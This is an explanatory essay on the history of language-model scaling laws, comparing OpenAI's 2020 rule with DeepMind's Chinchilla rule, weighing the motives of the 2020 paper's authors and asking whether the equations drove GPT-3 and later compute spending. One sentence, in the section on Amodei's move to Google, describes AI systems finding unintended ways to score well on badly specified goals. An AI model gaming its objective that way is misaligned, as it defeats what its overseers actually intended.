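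All three results mean that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. On DeepMind's figures, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is close to the best split for its compute budget. If the laboratory has 100 times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data, or 29 billion parameters and 70 billion tokens. DeepMind's rule gives 10 times each, or 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. With 10,000 times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 832 times the parameters and 12 times the data, while DeepMind's gives 100 times each. The disagreement between the rules hardly matters for small models, but it becomes very large at the scale of GPT-3.

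The DeepMind team tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about the same compute as training Gopher, which was four times as large but trained on about a fifth as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

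Two models are a small sample, as the team acknowledged, and Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer. But in a smaller direct comparison, at 10²¹ operations, the model sized by DeepMind's rule also outperformed the one sized by Kaplan's.

DeepMind's team agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that the best use of compute is to stop training well before a model stops improving, but disagreed about how early. They estimated that training of the largest models of the day had stopped much too early. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG had all trained on about 300 billion tokens, but DeepMind estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 4 trillion.

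*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers one way to measure this inefficiency, which is to divide the compute a run used by the compute it would have needed to reach the same loss with a good balance of model size and data. With DeepMind's equation and later researchers' refitted constants, the ratio is about 2 for Gopher and 3 for Megatron-Turing NLG. Both ratios are rough because they extrapolate the equation to models far larger than most of those it was fitted to.

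### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning rate, which in most training runs falls gradually towards zero to help the model reach a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues had set this decline to last for the full 131 billion tokens of a standard run and took their figures for shorter training from partway through. Those losses were therefore higher than they would have been in shorter runs where the learning rate declined fully. Two studies in 2024 tested this explanation, and neither found that it accounts for much of the gap.

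Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to how the OpenAI team counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embedding parameters, while DeepMind included them. The difference is negligible in a large model, but in a small one embeddings can outnumber all the other parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has nearly 5 million in its embeddings, and one with 100 million has about 22 million. Between these two models, the OpenAI team's count grows a hundredfold while the total grows only about 21-fold, so the best model size appears to rise faster than it does.

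To measure the effect, they used DeepMind's own equation to simulate models in OpenAI's size range, and left the embeddings out of the parameter count as OpenAI had. Optimal model size then appeared to grow as compute to the power of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the equation's constants they used. They also trained five tiny models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

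Porian and colleagues worked at about the OpenAI team's scale, with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the original method, then corrected one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent of model size on each of their two text collections. Before adjusting for batch size, the OpenAI team got an exponent of 0.88.

| Change, each added to those above | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
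| The 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and related settings, without the decline | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. It accounts for about 10% of the estimated computation for a large model and 90% for the smallest, but the OpenAI team had not counted it.

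Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 runs it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training time for many small models, so those models had to train for too long just to finish it. This made the best amount of data look too high at small compute budgets, so it seemed hardly to grow as budgets rose.

The two studies disagree about how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to it, while Porian and colleagues consider it the largest of three causes. The account by Porian and colleagues is probably better, because it starts from the raw 0.88 and is based on about a thousand times as much compute. But their experiments were smaller than DeepMind's. They also tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's own ratio, which could have favoured Chinchilla's answer.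 They checked this and thought the effect was small.

All three faults fade as models grow. The final layer takes up a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and the settings matter less. The rule for allocating compute was wrong because the OpenAI team measured a slope on small models, where the distortions were worst, and extended it to large ones. Leaving out the embeddings had also made the trend in loss look straighter, but not necessarily more accurate.

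### The compute law needs a floor

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that DeepMind's exponent for compute, about 0.15, and the OpenAI team's, 0.05, describe different quantities. The OpenAI team's exponent applies to the whole loss and DeepMind's only to the part above the floor, so the difference between them doesn't contradict the law for compute.

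If the loss has a floor of 1.8 and the part above the floor shrinks with compute at an exponent of 0.178, as in a later refit of DeepMind's data, then ten times the compute removes about 13% of the total loss at 3.0 but only about 3% at 2.0. The 2020 law predicts 11% in both cases. The two equations are hard to tell apart over the range that OpenAI tested but give very different forecasts near the floor.

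The law may also have benefited from luck. Porian and colleagues found that the long warm-up and large batches made the loss look too high, while leaving the final layer out of the count made the compute look too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the original and corrected methods gave almost the same curve of loss against compute.

### Reassessments since 2024

DeepMind's own analysis has needed corrections. Its third method disagreed slightly with the other two, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, traced the difference to fitting errors. Correcting them changed the exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that fitting parabolas biases the second method. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which varied the original procedure in several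 ways, concluded that DeepMind's guidance is robust.

The best ratio of text to parameters is less settled than the principle that the two should grow in equal proportion. The Chinese company DeepSeek found exponents for model size from 0.45 to 0.58, depending on the text, and suggested that models need less text per parameter when the text is better. Porian and colleagues got a result close to DeepMind's on one of the same text collections and suspect that DeepSeek repeated data in its run. Many developers also train smaller models for much longer than the rule calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. This takes them even further from Kaplan's advice.

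OpenAI's joint equation from 2020 has done worse than DeepMind's in at least one recent test. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both equations to runs with a single ratio of text to parameters, then used them to predict runs with other ratios. OpenAI's equation accounted for 50% of the variation on average, and DeepMind's for 78%.

*Skaling* (2026), however, brings back one feature of the OpenAI form. Its equation keeps DeepMind's separate exponents for parameters and data but raises the sum of the two terms to a power, as Kaplan and colleagues did. At the largest current budgets, the new equation's best ratio of text to parameters differs from DeepMind's by a factor of 100. If the new equation is right, growing both in proportion is still good advice, but DeepMind's formula gives a poor estimate of the exact ratio at today's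 scale.

### Three answers to how data should grow

DeepMind concluded that training data should grow as fast as the model. Baidu had earlier concluded that data should grow faster, and OpenAI that it should grow more slowly. The three labs were also answering different questions, and OpenAI's paper answered two.

| Study | Question | Data for a model eight times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues (Baidu) | Which model is best for a given data set? | 20 times |
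| Kaplan and colleagues, on overfitting | How much data keeps overfitting small? | 5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, on compute | Which split gives the lowest loss for a given budget? | 2 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (DeepMind) | Which split gives the lowest loss for a given budget? | 8 times |

Baidu's question suits a developer who has little data but can try many models. The concern then is that a model will memorise its examples, and the answer depends on how many passes it makes through them. DeepMind's models saw each piece of text at most once, so memorising was hardly an issue and the main constraint was the compute needed to process the text. The two results are therefore compatible, and Baidu's also came from a different type of model, recurrent networks. Only the figures 2 and 8 directly contradict each other, because only they answer the same question.

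### Credit for a rule that failed

If the most original part of the 2020 work was wrong, the case that its discoverers were hard to replace is weaker. Much of what survived has close predecessors. The equation DeepMind fitted has the same core as MIT's 2019 equation, and minimising it at fixed compute gives the condition the MIT team had already published. Someone with enough chips could have started from the MIT work and arrived at the better rule without the OpenAI paper.

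But nobody did so for more than two years. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the OpenAI team's framing of the question, including the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and compared their answer with the earlier one. The 2020 paper's answer was wrong, but it contributed by posing the question in a way that let others measure the answer. Porian and colleagues, who did as much as anyone to explain the error, still credit the paper with setting off an "explosion in the literature".

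A finding can have counterfactual impact even if it is wrong. Another group might have made a different mistake, or none, so a mistaken rule may owe more to the particular people who found it than a correct one does. If developers followed the mistaken rule, the OpenAI team's most distinctive effect on the next two years was a generation of models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The error was equivalent to losing a factor of about two or three in compute, which is small beside GPT-3's hundredfold increase, so the decision to train at that scale mattered far more than how developers divided compute between model size and training text.

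## Did concern about AI risk lead to the work?

The evidence does not establish that concern about AI risk produced the 2020 papers, though some of the people behind them had worried about dangerous AI for years. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" has ten authors. One of them, Dario Amodei, had voiced such concerns in public well before the work began, but he seems to have believed in the power of scale before he took up safety. Tom Brown probably shared the concerns. Jared Kaplan, who led the research with Sam McCandlish, gives quite different reasons for going into AI. The motives of the other seven are unclear.

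### The ten authors

Kaplan and colleagues list each author's contributions on the first page of their paper. The table adds what each author did when Amodei and others left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic, and any reason the author has given for working on AI.

| Author | Part in the work | Left for Anthropic in 2020–21? | Stated reason for working on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Led the research | Yes, co-founder | Boredom with physics, friends, the generality of AI |
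| Sam McCandlish | Led the research | Yes, co-founder | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei | Guidance throughout | Yes, co-founder | Faster science, and safety |
| Tom Brown | Transformer code | Yes, co-founder | Probably safety |
| Tom Henighan | LSTM experiments | Yes | Unclear |
| Alec Radford | Transformer code and text | No | Unclear |
| Rewon Child, Scott Gray | Transformer code | No | Unclear |
| Benjamin Chess, Jeffrey Wu | Text | No | Unclear |

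Half the authors went to Anthropic, which presented itself from the start as a company that put safety first, but this is only limited evidence that concern about AI risk motivated the scaling work. The founders had worked closely together on GPT-2, the scaling work and GPT-3, and Amodei told Big Technology that he had also left because he thought a company's leaders must be trustworthy. Someone could have followed him out of loyalty, or become worried about AI risk only after seeing GPT-3. Staying at OpenAI doesn't show indifference to safety either, since Wu later did safety research there.

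Better evidence comes from *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the founders that Anthropic published. One of them, almost certainly Brown, recalls that in 2016 he wanted to help with AI safety but was "not great at math". Some people told him he would need to be very good at decision theory. Others doubted that anything dramatic would happen in AI. He hesitated for six months, then joined OpenAI because people there told him an engineer could help with safety.

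Kaplan seems to have liked the scaling pattern first and become more alarmed by it later. Asked why he works on AI, he said that he had been "working on physics for a long time" and got bored, and that he wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei, one of those friends, says he never explicitly tried to recruit Kaplan but kept showing him results until he agreed that the models were very general. Kaplan may have been partly joking, but he gives a similar account in *Human Level AI by 2030?*, his slides for a talk at CERN, the European physics laboratory. He writes there that he started working on AI in about 2018 and that his perspective "slowly shifted". A version of the talk from about 2021 was titled "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision", and for the following year's version he proposes "Buy canned goods and tin foil hats".

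The paper's acknowledgements show that people concerned with AI risk read the drafts. Kaplan and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. But they also thank Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and two of Kaplan's colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, one an astrophysicist and the other a specialist in language processing. Authors thank whoever commented, so the list is better evidence of whom the team knew than of why they did the work.

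### Amodei's path from Baidu to OpenAI

Amodei trained as a physicist and turned to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. According to Big Technology, a breakthrough within four years of his death took the illness from killing half its patients to being 95% curable. Amodei came to think that biology was too complex for human researchers alone, and that AI was the only technology that could make up for their limits. His first reason for working on AI therefore gave him a reason to want powerful AI soon.

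Amodei saw smooth trends with scale in his work on Baidu's speech system, which persuaded him that scale mattered. The work also gave him his favourite example of unreliable AI. In a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he explains that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe an American perfectly and do terribly with a British or Indian accent. He didn't want engineers to put networks that fail silently and at random into cars and drones.

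At Google, his next employer, Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah and four others. The 2016 paper describes how ordinary machine learning can go wrong, for example when a system finds an unintended way to score well on a badly specified goal. Amodei told Wiblin that he had known of the AI safety community for a while but thought its arguments too abstract to act on. In the Anthropic conversation, one founder calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". He remembers talking to 20 researchers at Google to build support for publishing it, with the aim of having credible people at several institutions agree that the subject was real.

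Amodei told Wiblin that he moved to OpenAI because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside current AI research. In July 2017, a year after he arrived, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start. That month the blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, chose to interview Amodei because he was both a machine learning researcher and concerned about AI risk.

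His concern was moderate. He told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) couldn't destroy humanity. But he rejected the idea that this was likely, and guessed there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make such systems safe would become clear as they got closer. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm. His concern is enough to make him a safety-motivated researcher more than two years before the first scaling paper appeared, but it doesn't show that he studied scaling for that reason.

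### Worry first, or belief in scale first?

On one reading, people who feared powerful AI measured scaling to know what was coming. The founders say roughly this. In the Anthropic conversation, one recalls, and another agrees, that the scaling work "was done as part of the safety team" that Amodei had started, and that the team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take it, and safety, seriously.

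OpenAI's earlier work fits this account. Its Foresight Team had been measuring trends in AI before the scaling paper. Hernandez, a member of that team, discusses two of its results in the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Companies were using about 300,000 times more computation to train the best AI systems than in 2012, and better algorithms had made training 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. Hernandez had worked on forecasting methods at Open Philanthropy before he joined OpenAI, and Kaplan and colleagues thank him too. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he has also worked on scaling laws. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that the scaling laws grew out of the study of compute trends by another of Amodei's teams. A forecaster who had measured how fast compute was growing would naturally ask how much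 the added compute improved AI systems.

On the other reading, belief in scale came first and led to concern about safety. Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". Clark added that anyone who assumes AI will become as smart as a person can't help being concerned about safety. Anthropic's founders describe the same order in *Core Views on AI Safety*, where they write that they expect very rapid progress because of scaling, and that this expectation "led us to be concerned about AI safety". In *Jared Kaplan Statement*, written for the US Senate, Kaplan says that "we" discovered in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter. Members of the founding team then made the idea precise in 2019. By "we" Kaplan must mean the group, since he started in AI only in about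 2018.

In his interviews, Amodei also puts scale first, but the accounts differ on when he became sure of it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he traces it to his time at Baidu, when everyone else was saying that the field lacked the right algorithms. The summary of The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024) begins in 2018, with Amodei looking at one of OpenAI's first models and wondering what would happen if it had more and more data. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, he says GPT-2 gave him confidence in 2019. These dates can all be right if a hunch from 2014 took five years to become a conviction. But someone who turned out to be right about scaling is also likely to remember being sure of it early.

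All of these accounts were given after the event, by people whose company markets itself partly on its concern for safety. Statements made at the time are better evidence. In their paper, Kaplan and colleagues give no safety reason for the research. They say that language is a good field for studying AI and that they want to know what determines a model's performance. But the lack of a safety reason is weak evidence about their motives, because Amodei had told Wiblin in 2017 that safety researchers shouldn't have "every other word we say being AGI" and should work on problems they could test now. An author who followed that advice would have written the same paper whether or not he was worried about AI risk.

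The most likely order of events combines the two readings. Amodei came to believe in scale at Baidu, that belief made the risks seem nearer, and the risks gave him another reason to measure the effects of scale carefully. But the belief mattered more, because it was enough to lead researchers to do this work and worry about AI alone was not. Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu believed in scale and spent a year measuring its effects without mentioning a safety purpose. People who worried about AI but didn't believe in scale were more likely to end up doing decision theory, as some of Brown's advisers thought he should.

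Concern about AI risk may still have affected which curves the OpenAI team drew. The team derived a law for training compute, which Baidu's team never did, and a forecaster who already knows the trend in companies' compute use needs such a law to predict how well future models will perform. That connection is an inference, and Kaplan and colleagues also had an ordinary engineering reason to want a compute law, since it would help them choose the size of their next model.

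### Would OpenAI have done it without them?

If Amodei and his group had been elsewhere, OpenAI would probably still have trained larger language models. Radford created the first GPT in 2018, before the safety researchers became closely involved, and the obvious next step was to make it bigger. He also helped write the Transformer code and collect the text for the scaling paper. He has not cited safety as a reason for his work the way Amodei has. Sutskever believed in large networks early on. He made his name in 2012 with an image-recognition network that was very large for its day, and Hao describes him as keen to test his own hypothesis about scaling Transformers. His later career shows a different mix of motives from Radford's, as he helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI and left in 2024 to found a company called Safe Superintelligence.

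But the two of them might have gone more slowly. By Hao's account, many people at OpenAI doubted that language was the right direction until they saw GPT-2. Amodei and other safety researchers had worked with Radford to train a series of increasingly large models leading up to it. An early Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, and her account of its founders' years at OpenAI might be unreliable too. But the founders agree with her on this point, describing themselves in the Anthropic conversation as "the blob of people that were making things work", first on GPT-2 and then on scaling laws and GPT-3.

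It is harder to say who else at OpenAI would have done the measuring. The research required many training runs on models too small to be useful, and a taste for simple equations. Kaplan and McCandlish, both physicists, had worked with Amodei in 2018 on a way to predict how large a batch of text a training run can use efficiently, and they relied on it in the 2020 paper. One founder who came from physics says that AI researchers seemed afraid of ambitious ideas because earlier waves of enthusiasm had ended badly. Another joked that physicists think in grand schemes because they are arrogant. Someone who wanted to spend a large budget well would eventually have plotted loss against model size, but probably not in 2019 and over so wide a range.

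Much of this depends on Amodei and less of it on his motives. He brought Kaplan into AI by showing a friend some results, and Kaplan helped to recruit McCandlish. If Amodei had cared only about curing diseases, he would still have had the same friends and remembered Baidu's curves, but he might not have gone to OpenAI, which he chose partly as a place to work on safety. His concern about AI risk may have mattered most by bringing a believer in scale to a laboratory that could act on that belief.

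### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

Amodei and his colleagues gave several reasons why people who worry about AI should build more powerful AI, and some of those reasons date from well before the scaling laws.

The most specific safety reason for scaling up language models concerned human feedback. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Brown and others published a method for teaching a system what people want. A person compares two examples of the system's behaviour, and the system builds a model of the person's preferences from many such comparisons, then tries to satisfy that model. They first tried this on simulated robots and video games, where most human goals are harder to express than in language. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In the Anthropic conversation, one founder says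 that using this method was "the whole reason" for scaling the models up, since the existing ones weren't smart enough for it to work. Another recalls that people then feared a powerful AI might not understand human values or even be able to communicate, and that language models offered hope because they would have to absorb much of what people leave unsaid.

This explains why a safety team would want GPT-2 or something bigger, but not why it would want equations. The founders' only explanation for the equations is the argument about forecasting and being taken seriously. "The whole reason" is probably also an exaggeration, since Amodei hoped powerful AI would do a lot for science.

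A more general reason was the belief that safety work had to be done at the forefront of AI. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI as an institution held this view, and that a laboratory at the forefront would be better able to build safety into the final system. Hao reports that after GPT-2 Amodei applied this reasoning to language models, concluding that OpenAI should scale them as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to spare. That plan works only if the developer can keep its lead, so it is odd that the team published so much of what put it ahead.

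In 2017, before he had any scaling laws to publish, Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI progress. He said of safety research that "if anything maybe it accelerates progress a little bit", but he thought this effect was probably minor.

### Publishing the equations and withholding GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It said it was withholding the full model because people might misuse it, for instance to produce misleading news articles in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Several future founders of Anthropic worked on this staged release. One remembers using GPT-2 to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it might have huge policy implications. Amodei replied with something like "Yes." Another founder calls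 the release a "slightly strange, safety-oriented thing" that they did together, and sees Anthropic as a much larger one.

If Kaplan and colleagues had finished the work by September 2019, as they imply, they must have been measuring the benefits of larger models during those same months. They published in January 2020, without staging the release or warning about misuse or a race. They even ended by pointing readers to techniques for training bigger models, such as splitting one model across many chips.

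There is little public evidence that anyone at OpenAI argued for keeping the equations private. Doing so would not have been out of character for Amodei, since Big Technology reports that some colleagues found him too focused on secrecy about the technology's potential and on working with the government. But the founders' stated purpose was a reason to publish, because a forecast that nobody outside the company has seen can't persuade outsiders to take safety seriously. Publishing was also normal for a research laboratory. And by January 2020 the Baidu and MIT papers were already public, so secrecy could have protected only part of the result.

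OpenAI's decisions to withhold GPT-2 and publish the scaling paper are easier to reconcile if the team was thinking mainly about misuse. A person with a copy of GPT-2 could produce fake articles immediately, whereas a person with the scaling paper could do nothing harmful without a large number of chips. Publishing the equations would cause harm slowly, by leading other companies to spend more. Even with GPT-2, OpenAI withheld only the trained model. It described the method in a paper on the day of the announcement, and Connor Leahy, then a student, used the published information to train his own version before OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI therefore never treated the method for making a larger language model as the dangerous part, and equations for planning one would have looked safer still.

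Within about a year of the scaling paper, many of the same people had moved to Anthropic and changed their approach to publishing. Big Technology describes the company's early plan as building leading language models, adopting safe practices that would put pressure on others to do the same, and publishing what it learned, except for the core technical details of its models.

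## Did scaling laws cause GPT-3 and the spending that followed?

The 2020 equations could change the course of AI only if someone spent money differently because of them. In the usual story, OpenAI trained GPT-3 because of the equations, and other companies then paid for larger models because of GPT-3. There is good evidence that the equations determined GPT-3's design, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would not otherwise have paid for a model on that scale. The evidence that the equations changed spending is weakest for outside investors, most of whom waited until ChatGPT gave them a product to invest in.

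### What the equations decided

In the list of contributions at the end of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues write that Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and then used scaling laws to guide decisions about the size of the model and its data. The list dates from May 2020, before scaling was famous, so it is better evidence than interviews the same people gave years later.

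GPT-3's ratio of parameters to training tokens fits this account. The team cited the scaling paper as their reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compared a smaller version of GPT-3 with RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model from 2019. Each took about 50 petaflop/s-days to train, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. The smaller GPT-3 had 2.7 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, while RoBERTa-Large had 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion.

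Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. Suppose OpenAI had used that compute to process a trillion tokens, the number Google used for its T5 model in 2019. At six operations per parameter per token, the model would have had about 52 billion parameters. So the equations explain much of GPT-3's size of 175 billion parameters, and without them the same compute would probably have produced a model less than a third as large.

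The team also relied on the equations for smaller choices. Since a Transformer's shape hardly affects its loss, they set the depth and width to spread the work evenly over the chips. They trained seven smaller models alongside GPT-3, partly to test whether the power law would continue. Together, the seven took about 14% as much compute as GPT-3.

None of this shows that the budget came from the scaling-law equations. Brown and colleagues give two reasons for expecting a giant model to work. One is the smooth trend in loss that Kaplan and colleagues had measured. The other, which needed no equation, is that language models had grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters in about two years, and every increase had brought better results. Alec Radford had first shown a language model picking up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The team most hoped that a larger model would be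 better at this, which no equation predicted.

But in early 2020 the track record could also be taken as an argument against scaling. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, doubling model size had just gained only 1.5%. Some researchers concluded that expanding hardware and data by further factors of ten was the wrong path. GPT-3 then beat the previous best score by 8 percentage points with no examples in its prompt, and by 18 with several. Someone who had seen only the benchmark scores had some reason to stop before GPT-3, but the loss curve gave a reason to treat one disappointing benchmark as noise. This is the best argument that the scaling laws affected how large a bet OpenAI made, as well as the shape of the model.

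### The argument inside OpenAI

The main source on the decision itself is Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025). By her account, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful for training, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for one language model. Until then, people had called a model large if it trained on a few dozen chips. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that the plan would work, and some wanted to scale up in smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and the company's other leaders backed him.

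He may not have got every chip. Brown and colleagues write that they trained on "part of" a cluster provided by Microsoft. Lockwood, in *Microsoft supercomputers*, a collection of the company's public statements, confirms that the machine had 10,000 V100s and that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it. A rough calculation suggests that the run didn't need them all. A V100 can do at most about 125 trillion low-precision operations per second. If OpenAI got a quarter of that, the run would have taken about 12 days on the whole machine and under seven weeks on 2,500 chips.

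Big Technology describes the same commitment as a share of compute, reporting that OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of the company's total for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars. It gives a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-2, which agrees with Brown and colleagues' figure of tens of petaflop/s-days for GPT-2.

Hao's reliability is disputed. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* (2025) describes her as one of the few journalists to gain access to OpenAI, and she interviewed its leaders and scientists. The early Anthropic employee who called her unreliable was replying to an essay that quotes her book at length, and did not single out any claim about GPT-3. Brown and colleagues also support the main outline of her account, crediting Amodei with having "designed and led the research". Her claims about his colleagues' scepticism and his backers'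 reasons are the least well supported.

Hao does not list the scaling curves among the leaders' motives, which counts against the view that the equations were decisive. She reports that Amodei wanted a longer lead and Sutskever wanted to test his own hypothesis. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

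Amodei's belief in scale went back to his time at Baidu, and he had also put it in writing before he had the equations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he still holds the hypothesis he held in 2017, which he set out in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The document was not specifically about language models. He also recalls that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would date it to 2018, but either year is well before the scaling paper.

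Still, the equations answered the objection that Hao attributes to the sceptics, who wanted a predictable path. A curve measured over many model sizes could be used to predict the results of a hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues seem to have had their main results by about September 2019, when OpenAI had Microsoft's money and was planning how to use it. No source reports that anyone at OpenAI changed their mind after seeing the curve. Most likely, it made Amodei's group more confident and helped them defend increasing compute a hundredfold in one step rather than tenfold twice. A model with ten times GPT-2's compute would have cost about as much to train as T5, so the cautious route would have left OpenAI level with Google in 2020. OpenAI would then have needed a second tenfold increase to reach GPT-3, perhaps six months to a year later.

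### Microsoft paid first

GPT-3 also needed a large computer, and OpenAI got the money for it before the scaling laws were public. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. In March the computer scientist Richard Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", an essay on why general methods that exploit growing compute keep beating methods built on human expertise. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws six months later.

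Sutton's essay shows that the general idea was in circulation. It argued that methods relying on compute do best in the long run, but it didn't estimate how much improvement a given sum would buy. The scaling law equations made such estimates possible, though Microsoft seems to have invested without them.

Hao writes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, already favoured investing in OpenAI, but Bill Gates did not. He was not excited by OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 or its robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a system that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 some of OpenAI's researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which, by Hao's account, impressed him enough for the deal to go through.

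If this is right, a working example of a larger model attracted the money, not a measured scaling law. Safety-motivated researchers still contributed, because they had helped scale up GPT-2. Someone at Microsoft may have seen early scaling curves in private, but no published account mentions it. The case that scaling laws brought in the $1 billion is therefore very weak.

### Did compute grow faster after 2020?

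If the scaling laws changed how much people were willing to spend on training, the growth rate of training compute might have changed around 2020. Brown and colleagues estimate the compute used to train several earlier models, which allows a simple check.

| Model | Developer | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 6 | |
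| RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | July 2019 | 49 | 8 times |
| T5, largest version | Google | October 2019 | 382 | 8 times |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3,640 | 9.5 times |

GPT-3 was a slightly larger step in compute than the two before it, which Google and Facebook had taken before OpenAI published the equations. On this evidence, OpenAI kept up a pace that others had set, and the growth in language models' compute did not speed up. The table makes the trend look a little neater than it was because it leaves out GPT-2, which had already used tens of petaflop/s-days in early 2019. This omission doesn't affect the last two steps.

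Across AI as a whole, however, GPT-3 fell well below the earlier trend in training compute. In *AI and Compute*, a 2018 post for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold a year. The last system in their data was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from October 2017, which used well over 1,000 petaflop/s-days. More than two and a half years later, GPT-3 used only about two or three times as much. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest run of May 2020 would have used hundreds of times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

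The research group Epoch AI has data covering a longer period. A 2024 study of that data by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán found that the training compute of frontier models grows by four to five times a year. Compute for language models grew faster than this until about 2020, when they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds, and then settled near the general rate. So there is no sign that growth sped up after the scaling laws were published, and if anything it slowed.

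An unbroken trend would count against the strongest version of the claim, that scaling laws set off a new era of growth, but it would not show that they were irrelevant. Staying on such a trend costs several times as much each year, even after allowing for better chips, so someone has to find a new reason to spend the money, and scaling laws may have supplied one. Without them, growth might have stalled just as the costs became large, and a chart of what happened cannot rule this out.

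The data are also too rough to reveal a modest acceleration. At Epoch's growth rate, a model that arrives a year early uses only four or five times as much compute as the trend predicts, and individual models often differ from the trend by that much. At 4.5 times a year, the record for language models would have grown from T5's 382 petaflop/s-days to about 920 in the seven months between T5 and GPT-3. GPT-3 used four times that, which puts it about 11 months ahead of the trend. But it was not ahead of the faster trend that language models had followed since BERT. The compute data are therefore consistent with an acceleration of anywhere from zero to about a year, and give little support to a much longer one.

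### What the mistaken rule cost

The equations also led developers to make their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, as DeepMind showed in 2022. According to DeepMind's equation, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted, GPT-3 should have the same loss as a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. That model would have needed about 60% of GPT-3's compute, so OpenAI wasted roughly 40% of the run.

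The waste was small, probably around $10 million if the whole GPT-3 project cost tens of millions. A better split between model size and training data wouldn't have made the model dramatically better either, since on the same budget it would have lowered GPT-3's predicted loss by less than 1%.

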